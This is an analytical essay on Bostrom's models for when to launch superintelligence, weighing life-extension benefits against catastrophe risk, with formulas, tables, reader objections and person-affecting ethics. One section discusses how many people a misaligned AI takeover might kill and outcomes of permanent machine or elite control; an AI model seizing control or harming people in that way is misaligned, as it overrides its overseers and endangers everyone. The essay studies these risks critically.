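A medical gain counts in favour of deploying advanced AI only if people could not get it more safely. Many of the successes so far came from narrow tools, which do one kind of task and have no means of taking over anything. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of nearly 200 million proteins. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a network trained to predict which chemicals kill bacteria identified the antibiotic candidate halicin. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models of DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They built nearly 300, of which 16 worked, and CAS reports that a mixture of the new viruses stopped bacteria that had evolved resistance to the original virus. People could misuse a tool that writes working viruses, but that danger doesn't depend on whether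 the tool itself would resist control.

Governments and investors could also fund research on ageing directly. Altman has put $180 million into Retro Bio, which hopes to add up to ten years of healthy life and plans a trial on Alzheimer's disease, according to News Maven's *The first drug designed by an AI*. By comparison, investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025. More money could now advance several ordinary research goals that Amodei thinks longer life requires, such as better markers of ageing. But money alone has a poor record. The drug industry spends some $140 billion a year on human trials, and the share of candidates that win approval has hardly changed in decades.

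Defenders of general AI reply that these alternatives would come too late for people who are now old. Amodei forecasts a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs the robots or people who carry them out, and invents new methods. He says the most common misunderstanding of this forecast is to think of AI as a tool for analysing data. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape but can't work out which protein matters in Alzheimer's disease. If ordinary research would need fifty years to produce a treatment for ageing, speeding up a few of its steps won't help an eighty-year-old, who can expect to live less than ten more years.

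This is a good reason to want more than narrow tools, but Amodei's own numbers limit its force. His five to ten years begin when the system exists, so even if it arrived tomorrow, many of today's eighty-year-olds would die before the treatments came. A sixty-year-old could often wait through several years of safety work and still benefit. The reply is strongest for people in between, who would live long enough to benefit if the system were launched now but not if it were delayed.

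Medical progress may also not require superintelligence. If slow experiments are the main obstacle, they would delay a superintelligence too, leaving it with little advantage over a weaker system. If the main obstacle is a shortage of good ideas, greater intelligence would help more, but Amodei expects his compressed century from AI equivalent to something like a very large team of excellent scientists. Today's agents are weaker still. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that they take over the analysis and coordination work that slows laboratories down, so that people can make the critical discoveries. A developer might therefore get much of the medical benefit by stopping at systems of roughly human ability. Their alignment would also be uncertain, but they would probably be easier to control than a system far more intelligent than its supervisors.

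The evidence so far supports faster early drug discovery but not rejuvenation. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026. Neither rentosertib nor zasocitinib is a treatment for ageing. Rejuvenation may still be possible, and today's systems are a poor test of it because they are much weaker than the one Amodei describes. But anyone who counts centuries of extra life as the benefit of a successful launch has to multiply them by the chance that success would bring them, and nobody has yet measured anything that would show what that chance is.

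## How much risk of death longer life could justify

To estimate how much risk centuries of extra life would justify, Bostrom starts with a go/no-go model in which the only options are to launch superintelligence at once or never launch it. The model assumes that a successful launch is certain to extend life, giving the average person another 1,400 years instead of the 40 they would have without a launch. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

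A launch with catastrophe probability *p* therefore gives people an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 more years. This exceeds the 40 years they would expect without a launch whenever *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, the average is 42 years, so by this measure people gain two years by accepting a 97% chance of death.

Both inputs are rough. Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of 73, and rounding. When a reader of the forum version called the 1,400 years arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. The result doesn't depend much on either number. If people had 80 years left without AI, the limit on acceptable risk would fall only to 94%, and if success gave them 200 years instead of 1,400, the limit would still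 be 80%.

### The general formula

Bostrom also gives a general version, which allows for life getting better as well as longer. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without advanced AI, and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If the yearly risk of death never changes, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, so 40 years corresponds to an *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, and 1,400 years to an *m*₁ of about 0.07%. The fraction in the formula is the quality-adjusted life people already expect, divided by what they would expect after a successful launch. If that fraction is a tenth, they should accept up to a 90% risk of death from the launch.

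Making life twice as good raises the limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra years have already pushed it close to 100%. Reducing the number of years gained has a much larger effect. If success added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remained untreatable, people would expect 60 more years instead of 40, and the limit would be 33%. The 150-year lifespan that Amodei forecasts would add about 75 years, for a limit of 65%.

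The formula can also account for doubt about whether rejuvenation is possible. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 more years of life and otherwise leaves them with the 40 they already had. If the superintelligence is aligned, people can then expect 176 more years on average, and the tolerable risk is still 77%. Even if the chance of rejuvenation is only 1%, the limit is 25%, which implies that someone who thinks rejuvenation will almost certainly fail should still accept a one-in-four risk that everyone dies. That is hard to believe, and the most likely problem is the assumption that each of those 1,400 years is worth as much as next year.

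### Caring less about distant years

People often care less about a benefit the further away it is. Economists call this pure time preference and represent it with a yearly discount rate. Bostrom keeps it separate from the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, because the model already includes that chance. At a rate of 3%, a year of life fifty years from now is worth about 22% of a year now, and one a century away about 5%.

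Discounting means adding the discount rate to the yearly risk of death before dividing. At a 3% rate, life without AI is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 discounted years, and life after a success is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. The tolerable risk is therefore 1 − 18.2/32.6, about 44%. Bostrom doesn't print this figure, but it follows from the paper's formulas and agrees with his results for launch dates. At the same rate, and with no hope of making AI safer, he finds that launching at once is best if the risk is 20%, and never launching is best if it is 50%. His low rate of 1.5% would give a limit of 61%, and his high rate of 5% a limit of 32%.

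With discounting, the length of life after a launch almost stops mattering. At 3%, even an endless life is worth only 33.3 discounted years, which raises the limit from 44% to 45%. Better quality of life, which made little difference without discounting, now matters a great deal. If life after a launch were twice as good, the limit would be 72%, and if it were ten times as good, 94%. Anyone who discounts the future and wants to justify a very high risk therefore has to argue that life would be much better as well as longer.

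The 44% limit also depends on the simplifying assumption that people face a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, about three times today's worldwide rate of roughly 0.8%. This doesn't affect the result without discounting, because only the average of 40 remaining years matters. With discounting, it makes life without AI look worse than it is, because most people's deaths are decades away and they will live through the early years, which count most. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, those years would be worth 23.3 discounted years and the limit would fall to about 28%. The true figure probably lies between 28% and 44%, because some people die young.

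A defender of very high limits can reply that pure time preference is just impatience. Most people would say a twenty-year-old was making a mistake if they cared less than a quarter as much about being alive at seventy as about being alive now, and it is odd to let that mistake settle whether humanity should take a risk. This is a fair objection to discounting, but anyone who accepts it must return to a model in which a 1% chance of rejuvenation justifies a 25% chance of extinction, and find another way to avoid that conclusion.

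### Whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the next

One way to value a longer life is to assume that each extra year is worth less than the one before. Ten extra years are then worth more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would otherwise die at 1,390. Economists often model this by making the value of *x* years proportional to *x* raised to the power 1 − γ, where γ is the curvature of utility over life-years. With a curvature of zero, every year is worth the same. According to Bostrom, health economists who have estimated the power usually find values between 0.65 and 0.85. His middle case uses a curvature of 0.26, which gives a power of 0.74.

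Curvature of that size makes little difference to the tolerable risk. With fixed spans of 40 and 1,400 years and no discounting, the longer life is worth about 14 times as much as the shorter one instead of 35 times, so the tolerable risk is 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or about 93%. Like the 44%, this figure is calculated from the paper's formulas. Across the range of curvature estimates from health economics, the limit runs from 90% to 95%.

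Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss in which heads doubled their remaining lifespan and tails killed them immediately. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept if the chance of death were 40%. With that curvature, a healthy person with forty years left would take a 40% chance of dying today for a 60% chance of living eighty more years. If that seems far too bold, then a curvature of 0.26 is too low for decisions like this one, however well it fits the choices that health economists study.

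The table shows how the lifespan that AI might make possible interacts with the other assumptions. In each case, people would have 40 years left to live without AI. Only the 33% and 97% figures appear in the paper; the others are calculated from its formulas.

| Average years left after a success | All years count equally | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good | Curvature of 0.26, no discount |
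|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| 115 | 65% | 30% | 65% | 54% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 72% | 93% |

Every limit in the table is far above the 2% that Aaronson set for himself. The limit falls to a few percent only with a further assumption, such as doubt about rejuvenation. For example, the limit is about 7% with a 3% discount rate and a 10% chance that success brings 1,400 years of life.

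### If the value of life has a ceiling

With a curvature of 0.26, the value of a life grows without limit as the life gets longer, so a long enough extension can justify almost any risk. When the value has an upper bound, the justifiable risk is limited too. If 40 more years are already worth half the maximum value of further life, no extension, not even immortality, can justify a risk above 50%. If they are worth nine tenths of the maximum, the limit is 10%. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk for the chance to live to a thousand. If they refuse because they don't much want the extra centuries, they must value the life they already expect at more than 99% of the longer one. But they may refuse because the risk falls on everyone, even if they would gladly take a 1% risk with their own lives.

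Bostrom tests a bounded function in an appendix and finds that it gives broadly similar launch dates. The test is weaker than it sounds because he sets the function's ceiling very high. He matches its curvature to his middle case at the value of the whole prize, about 65 discounted and quality-adjusted years, and as a result the prize reaches less than a quarter of the ceiling. People who think a normal lifespan already provides most of life's value would set the ceiling much lower.

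He discusses a view of that kind, which he calls the "full cup". On this view it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little, just as pouring more water into a full cup adds nothing. A thirty-year-old who expects to reach seventy would then gain almost no valuable years from a launch. The tolerable risk would be close to zero if life also got no better, and about 50% if it became twice as good.

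Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at around seventy. He argues that people undervalue the years after that because they associate them with illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which a successful AI launch would remove. He also cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Relatives and others who made decisions for the patients underestimated this reluctance, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less.

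The patients' answers are good evidence that people still want to live after seventy, even in poor health. They are much weaker evidence about the value of a fifth or tenth century, because the patients were choosing between months. They also raise a problem for Bostrom's assumption that quality of life would improve by 100% or more, which the high limits depend on when he applies a 3% discount. If someone would trade at most one month in twelve for excellent health, a year in excellent health is worth at most 12/11 of a year in their present state, an improvement of about 9%. That would raise the 44% limit only to about 49%. Bostrom could answer that superintelligence would offer far more than good health, including wealth and experiences nobody has had. That may be true, but the patients' answers don't support it.

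### Outcomes other than cure or extinction

A misaligned AI might neither cure people nor kill all of them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a takeover would kill a large share of humanity but probably not all of it. He warns that his notes are low-effort and the subject is very speculative. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people was more like 50% than 99%.

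Bostrom cites both and infers that the tolerable chance of *misalignment* could be higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. This follows only if the survivors do well. Suppose a misaligned AI killed half of humanity and left everyone else with their ordinary 40 years. Launching an AI certain to be misaligned would then cut average remaining life from 40 years to 20. To break even, the survivors would have to live an average of 80 years after the launch, so the AI would have to give them much of the medical benefit people had hoped for from an aligned one. A misaligned AI might not do this, even if it had no goal of killing people.

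A launch could also go badly because the AI does exactly what its owners want. One reader of Bostrom's forum version feared that a few powerful people would align the AI to themselves and dominate everyone else forever. Another replied that nobody would have an economic reason to enslave anyone once machines did all work better than people, and that selfish but not cruel rulers might keep everyone comfortable at trivial cost. The first reader answered that the powerful also want to feel dominant. Better machines would remove one motive for oppression but also one of the main protections against it, because rulers who don't need people's work have less to lose by mistreating them.

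How much this matters depends on what life under such rulers would be like. A long and comfortable life without political freedom might still be better than 40 ordinary years. Lifelong captivity or torture could be worse than death, and could last 1,400 years for someone kept young that long. The go/no-go model cannot represent such fates because its quality weights are always positive. One reader thought Bostrom had excluded them as too exotic for a paper about ordinary considerations. Another objected that fates worse than death occur every day, and that medicine powerful enough to cure ageing could make far worse ones possible.

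Suppose there is a chance *s* of an outcome as bad as the good outcome is good. If the good outcome is worth 1,400, the terrible one is worth −1,400 and extinction is worth zero. The expected value of launching is then

(1 − *p* − *s*) × 1,400 − *s* × 1,400 = (1 − *p* − 2*s*) × 1,400

This is more than 40 only if *p* + 2*s* is below 97%. Each percentage point of *s* counts twice as much as a point of *p* because extinction only deprives people of the good outcome, while the terrible outcome also inflicts an equal harm. A 10% chance of the terrible outcome lowers the tolerable chance of extinction from 97% to 77%, or from 44% to 24% with a 3% discount.

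Some people think that extreme suffering is much worse than extreme happiness is good. If the terrible outcome were ten times as bad as the good one is good, each percentage point of *s* would lower the acceptable risk of death by eleven points. A 9% chance of the terrible outcome would then rule out launching even in the undiscounted model, and a chance of just over 4% would rule it out with the discount. A full comparison would also count the chance that a world that never launched falls under a permanent tyranny, but the go/no-go model leaves out such fates whether or not the AI is launched.

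Another reader pointed out that the benefits might not reach everyone. In the extreme case where only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got 1,400 years and everyone else's lifespan stayed the same, the average would rise by less than five hours, and the tolerable risk would be about 1 in 80,000. If the treatments reached a tenth of humanity, the average would be 176 years and the tolerable risk 77%, the same as when everyone has a one-in-ten chance of rejuvenation. But the average doesn't reflect that nine people in ten would be risking their lives for a benefit that went entirely to somebody else.

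### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

A reader of the forum version objected to this. Because *p* can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, the same arithmetic applies to a bargain in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live another 1,400 years. In a world of eight billion, the bargain would kill 7.76 billion people for the sake of 240 million. The average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, but the reader thought people would overwhelmingly find the bargain reprehensible.

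The reader then argued that the gamble is worse than the bargain for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. After the bargain, 240 million people could have descendants, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. The bargain needn't be unfair to those who die, because one could choose the survivors by lottery, or in groups to keep families and friends together. So someone who finds the bargain horrible should find the gamble at least as bad.

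Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below that level under the stated assumptions. The model leaves out how benefits are distributed and whether extra years lose value, so he goes on to more complicated models. His reply is a reasonable account of the arithmetic, but the paper's wording encourages the stronger reading. Bostrom heads the tables that give the 97% and 33% limits "Acceptable AI-risk", and his abstract describes high catastrophe probabilities as "often worth accepting".

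The reader answered that the later models change the percentage but still have the same problem. In one of them, the decision-maker can also choose the launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch happens when the risk is still 32%. The corresponding bargain would kill nearly a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer.

One of Bostrom's two reasons for treating the gamble and the bargain differently is that the bargain is a lottery. Everyone has the same chance, but some people die while others get centuries to live, and some egalitarians object to unequal results even when the chances were equal. This difference is real, but people are equal after a failed gamble only because they are all dead, which is a poor reason to prefer the gamble.

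His other reason is stronger. Killing people may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Most people accept some distinction of this kind, and it could help justify a government's decision not to ban AI. It is a much weaker defense of the company that launches the system, because the company would be taking the step that might kill everyone.

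## How long it is worth waiting for safer AI

Even if launching AI is better than never launching it, launching later may be better still. Someone who would accept a 20% risk of catastrophe today might do better to wait a year and accept 18%, but people will die during that year. Kelsey Piper wants AI development to slow down, but she writes frankly about the harm of delay in *The costs of caution* (2023). She was responding to a man on Twitter who had told supporters of a moratorium to think of terminally ill people, who don't have time to wait.

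### What a day of delay costs

Piper estimates that about 150,000 people die each day, slightly below Bostrom's figure of 170,000, and thinks sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. Five million families a year lose a child under five. She expects AI that can do scientists' work to provide the equivalent of hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, all better than any human, compared with tens of thousands today. She argues that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI.

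Her grandparents are in their nineties, and faster AI may be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. She still favours caution, because humanity could not recover from the catastrophe she fears. One reader, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, reached the same conclusion.

Treatments take years to test and distribute, so a launch would save hardly anyone on the day itself, but delaying it would still lose about as many lives as if treatments arrived at once. If treatments always arrive ten years after a launch, then launching a day later means they arrive a day later, and the people they would have saved on one day ten years from now die. The delay would lose fewer lives if ordinary medicine improves in the meantime, or if better methods of testing drugs shorten the ten years.

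Another of Piper's readers pointed out that cures already exist for many of the worst diseases, but the patients can't afford them. Many young children die for this reason. Piper expects economic growth to bring medicine within reach of the poor, and AI might speed that up, but governments and donors could prevent many of these deaths without it. The daily death toll is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of lives lost to a day's delay than to an estimate of it.

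### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's timing model keeps the yearly risks of death from his go/no-go model, with *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at about 0.07%, but the decision-maker can choose the launch date. Until launch, safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. If that proportion is 10%, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The formulas use the equivalent continuous rate, *r* = −ln(1 − 0.10), or about 10.5%.

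If the launch takes place after *t* years, the average person can expect to live

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁

more years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, compare what a little more waiting gains and loses. It lowers the catastrophe probability at a rate of *r* × *p*. It also exposes people to ordinary death at a rate of *m*₀, but someone who dies waiting loses the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *m*₀ × (1 − *p*). There is a small further gain of *m*₁, because time spent waiting is also time alive. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

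*r* × *p* + *m*₁ > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)

and the best moment to launch is when *p* has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

With 10% yearly safety progress, this threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about eight months to fall to the threshold, and one that starts at 50% takes a little over nine years.

The nine-year wait matters much more than the eight-month one. By the same formula, launching immediately at a 50% risk gives people an average of 700 more years, and waiting raises this to about 910. At a 20% risk, launching immediately gives 1,120 years, and the best wait adds less than one. A much longer wait wouldn't cost a large share of those years either. A reader of Bostrom's forum version reprogrammed the model and found that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations could wait eleven years instead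 of eight months. They could still expect 1,008 years of life, and the risk at launch would be only about 6%. (The reader also found an error in one of Bostrom's tables. With a 95% initial risk and 1% yearly progress, the best wait is about 31 years, not 14.)

Bostrom recalculates the waits to account for discounting, better quality of life and the diminishing value of extra life-years. The table shows his results for safety progress of 10% a year.

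| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| As above, with a curvature of 0.26 over life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it reduces the value of distant centuries much more than the harm of dying soon. It can shorten the wait if life after a launch would be much better, since waiting postpones the improvement. If life becomes twice as good and the risk starts at 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

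Doubts about rejuvenation also lengthen the wait. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 20%, the wait is nearly three years if success has only a 10% chance of bringing the extra centuries, and more than thirteen years if that chance is 1%.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour launching early

In Bostrom's model, the best wait first lengthens and then shortens as safety research speeds up. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

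Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, a year's wait lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. Ordinary deaths during that year lower people's chance of living to see a successful launch by about one and a quarter points, so waiting isn't worth it. If safety work removes 90% a year, the risk falls to 5% after one year and to about 1% after 1.7 years, when there is little left to remove. The longest worthwhile wait is about 9.6 years, when safety work removes just under 8% a year.

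An optimist and a pessimist about alignment research could therefore both want an early launch. The pessimist would launch at a 50% risk because research is hardly reducing it, and the optimist would launch after less than two years at a 1% risk. The case for a long delay is strongest for someone who believes that alignment is difficult but that steady work can solve it. The model doesn't support a temporary pause for someone who thinks alignment is insoluble, because with no progress its result is the same as the go/no-go model's.

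The model treats the rate of safety progress as fixed, but people can raise it by putting more money and talent into safety research. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the rate from 10% to 50% a year would shorten the best wait by more than five years and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 3%. Faster progress should therefore appeal both to people who fear delay and to people who fear catastrophe.

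### Too many deaths in the model

A yearly death rate of 2.5% in a world of 8.2 billion people means 205 million deaths a year, or about 560,000 a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom himself quotes. The constant rate produces the right average of forty remaining years, but only because it puts too many deaths in the next few years and assumes some people live far beyond a hundred.

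This error is harmless in the undiscounted go/no-go model but makes a large difference to timing, because the loss from a short wait depends on how many people die during it. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. Using that rate in the timing rule, with everything else unchanged, lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 6%. For a starting risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, and for 50%, from nine years to about twenty. These are new calculations from Bostrom's formula, not his own results, and commenters on his forum version don't seem to have raised the point.

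Counting lives shows why the change is so large. Taking a year to lower the risk from 20% to 18% saves an expected 164 million people out of 8.2 billion. In the model, 205 million people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them. Waiting therefore also loses an expected 164 million lives and roughly breaks even. At the real death rate, the expected loss is only about 50 million.

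A constant annual death rate of 0.76% is too low for a long wait, because the people now alive are getting older. At that rate they would live another 130 years on average. A fairer calculation starts at 0.76% and raises the rate by about 3.7% a year, which brings the average back to forty years. The best wait is then about eight years if the risk starts at 20% and about fifteen if it starts at 50%. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to between 8% and 11%.

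A rule that counts only the living can still reach its launch date, because it sets a level of risk rather than a number of years, and safety work keeps lowering the risk whoever is alive. One reader of the forum version had worried that each year's population would choose the same delay again, so the launch would never come. The date could still slip, though. People alive today might plan to launch in eight years, but by then births would have made the population younger than the surviving members of today's population, and this younger population would prefer to wait closer to eleven years.

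Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, and the correction doesn't change the general pattern that very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. But it does overturn his finding that the best delay is typically less than ten years unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. The corrected results don't support refusing all substantial risk, either. With 10% yearly progress, launching immediately is still best if the risk is already below 6%, which is three times the most Aaronson said he would accept.

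### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The discussion so far has assumed that a year of safety work lowers the risk by the same proportion whenever it takes place. Bostrom doubts this, because researchers can't yet study the system they will eventually have to make safe. His multiphase model divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and researchers spend it working on weaker systems and general theory. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch, when researchers can examine the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work.

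Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall" that soon runs out, because people solve the easiest problems first. In his scenarios, he assumes that the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2 and 25% for the following year, which together cut it by almost half in less than sixteen months. It then falls at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that.

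In the scenario where the system is ready now and the later rate is 5%, the best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. The launch then takes place at a risk of about 10% or 26%. From an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because these are the points at which he assumes that progress slows down. The model gives a reason to pause for as long as the rapid gains last, but his assumptions largely determine how long that is. (He also considers launch dates that depend on the results of safety tests.)

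He then asks whether it would help to reach Phase 2 sooner. Suppose AGI would normally be ready in five years and safety work would lower the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Five years of ordinary work would lower the risk by 23%, about half as much as the first sixteen months of Phase 2. If the risk starts at 80%, hurrying has no benefit, and the best launch comes 2.2 years after the system would normally be ready.

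Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". One reader of the forum version compared it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The comparison reflects the main practical worry, which is whether developers who had raced to build the system would then stop.

Pausing before launch makes sense if studying the real system is especially useful, but hurrying to build that system makes sense only if, in addition, the earlier years of research add little and haste doesn't make the system more dangerous. In the model, the safety gains from studying the real system are equally large whether researchers have had twenty years to prepare or none. In practice, they might need years of work on weaker systems to develop the tools for examining a stronger one, in which case hurrying would sacrifice some of those gains. The model also includes no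 danger before launch, although a system powerful enough to kill everyone might do serious harm during testing.

### If medicine improves without superintelligence

The harm done by waiting depends on the background death rate, which could change before a launch. Bostrom thinks that if the rate changes sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, it is more likely to rise, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons or provokes a major war. When he doubles the death rate during Phase 2, the best pause for a system with an initial risk of 20% shrinks from 1.3 years to about six and a half months, again assuming that the system is ready now and the later rate of progress is 5%.

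A medical breakthrough would instead make it worth waiting longer. The launch threshold in the basic rule depends on *m*₀ − *m*₁, the difference between the death rates before and after a launch. If ordinary medicine cut the model's 2.5% death rate by 90%, the threshold would fall from 19% to less than 2%, and the best wait starting from a 20% risk would grow from eight months to nearly 24 years. If medicine eliminated the difference, the threshold would be zero, and people who cared only about living longer would never have a reason to accept the risk.

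People could choose to wait longer as soon as they could see such a breakthrough coming. Bostrom imagines that they become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then delay the launch by fifty years to allow more safety work. People would die at today's rate for the first five years and at about a tenth of that rate for the next 45, so the total deaths would be fewer than in ten years at today's rate.

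Bostrom finds that a breakthrough in life extension has a smaller effect on the best pause once he includes discounting and a better life after the launch. In one scenario, people already have a life expectancy of 1,400 years when the system becomes ready, and the launch initially has a 50% chance of killing everyone. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause is 6.3 years, compared with 1.3 years at the usual death rate, and the risk after that pause is still 20%. With a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause is nearly fifteen years. People who could live for centuries would then be risking extinction to get a better life sooner, rather than to save lives.

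The best launch date depends heavily on how likely people are to find another way to extend life in the next few decades. A reader of the forum version complained that Bostrom examines eight scenarios for safety progress but never estimates this chance, which is a serious gap. Replying to a similar objection about cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, Bostrom agreed that progress in either cryonics or longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait. He thought existing methods might already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them. If everyone did, and half could later be revived, roughly half as many lives would be lost by waiting.

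Bostrom added that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible. He was less hopeful about how soon such AI would lower death rates, but a pause of several years would give new treatments some time to reach patients. Each treatment that arrived during the pause would reduce the harm of continuing it, so the best pause could be longer than first planned.

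## Whether only existing people count

Bostrom's launch dates all depend on counting only people alive today. Including everyone who might live later changes the tolerable risk far more than any assumption about discounting or safety progress does.

### Which people a person-affecting view counts

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that happiness matters because it is good for somebody. On his view, a couple who decide not to have a child deprive nobody of a happy life, since there is no child to miss it. He later wrote that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

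Presentism, the narrowest version of this idea, counts only people alive at the time of the choice. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses this version. For a presentist, a launch that kills everyone is as bad as eight billion early deaths and no worse.

A wider version, necessitarianism, counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including people not yet born. The two versions count the same people if the choice is between launching today and never launching. A failed launch would prevent all later births, so nobody born later is certain to exist whichever we choose.

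They disagree if nobody can launch yet. Suppose the system will take ten years to build, and the choice is between launching it then and waiting longer. Parents will have about 1.3 billion children in those ten years either way, and a failed launch would kill them too. Presentism ignores these children, while necessitarianism counts them. Most would have long lives ahead of them even without AI, so they would have less reason to hurry than today's adults. With 10% yearly safety progress and realistic death rates, Bostrom's timing rule implies that launching in ten years would be best for people now alive if the risk were then below about 9%. Including the children lowers that limit to about 6%. (Both figures are new calculations from his formula.)

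Leaving the children out is hard to justify. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The injury is just as serious even though the child did not exist when he left the glass. A presentist can answer that the children will count once they exist, so anyone deciding on launch day would have to include them. But that doesn't help the children if people today commit everyone to a launch date.

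A third view, which philosophers call the asymmetry, treats happy and miserable lives differently. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, but few think it wrong not to create a happy one. Narveson accepted both judgements because the miserable child would exist and suffer, while nobody loses anything if the happy child is never created.

On this view, it isn't bad that extinction prevents happy lives, but it would be very bad if deploying AI created huge numbers of suffering people or AIs. Any long human future will contain some miserable lives, and if happy lives can't make up for them, a painless extinction would be an improvement as far as future people are concerned. Some defenders avoid this awkward conclusion by holding that happy lives can cancel out miserable ones but give no reason to create anybody.

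### The non-identity problem

In Parfit's best-known example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, although its life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. Her decision seems like a mistake, but it isn't worse for the child she has, who would otherwise never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

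He also gave an example from public policy. A community chooses an energy policy that raises living standards for a century but leaves dangerous waste behind. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about age forty. The policy changed whom people met and when they had children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer policy. Their lives were worth living, so the policy was not worse for them.

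The same reasoning applies to a launch that leaves humanity under permanent control by machines or a small elite. The people alive at the time would be worse off, but their great-grandchildren would not be, as long as those great-grandchildren had lives worth living, because different people would have existed without the launch. A person-affecting view can therefore treat this permanent control as a harm to little more than one generation.

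The problem also undermines necessitarianism. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that different actions lead to different sperm fertilising different eggs. Any choice that significantly affects the future therefore changes who will exist, apart from people already conceived. Two plans for AI would affect people's jobs and movements differently from the start, so hardly any child born more than a few years later would exist under both. Strictly applied, necessitarianism then ignores the 1.3 billion children as well. A defender could give weight to however many children will exist under every plan, regardless of who they are, but would then have to abandon the idea that a worse outcome must be worse for particular people.

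Parfit gave up that idea. He thought that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. He also compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

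### One percentage point against ten million years

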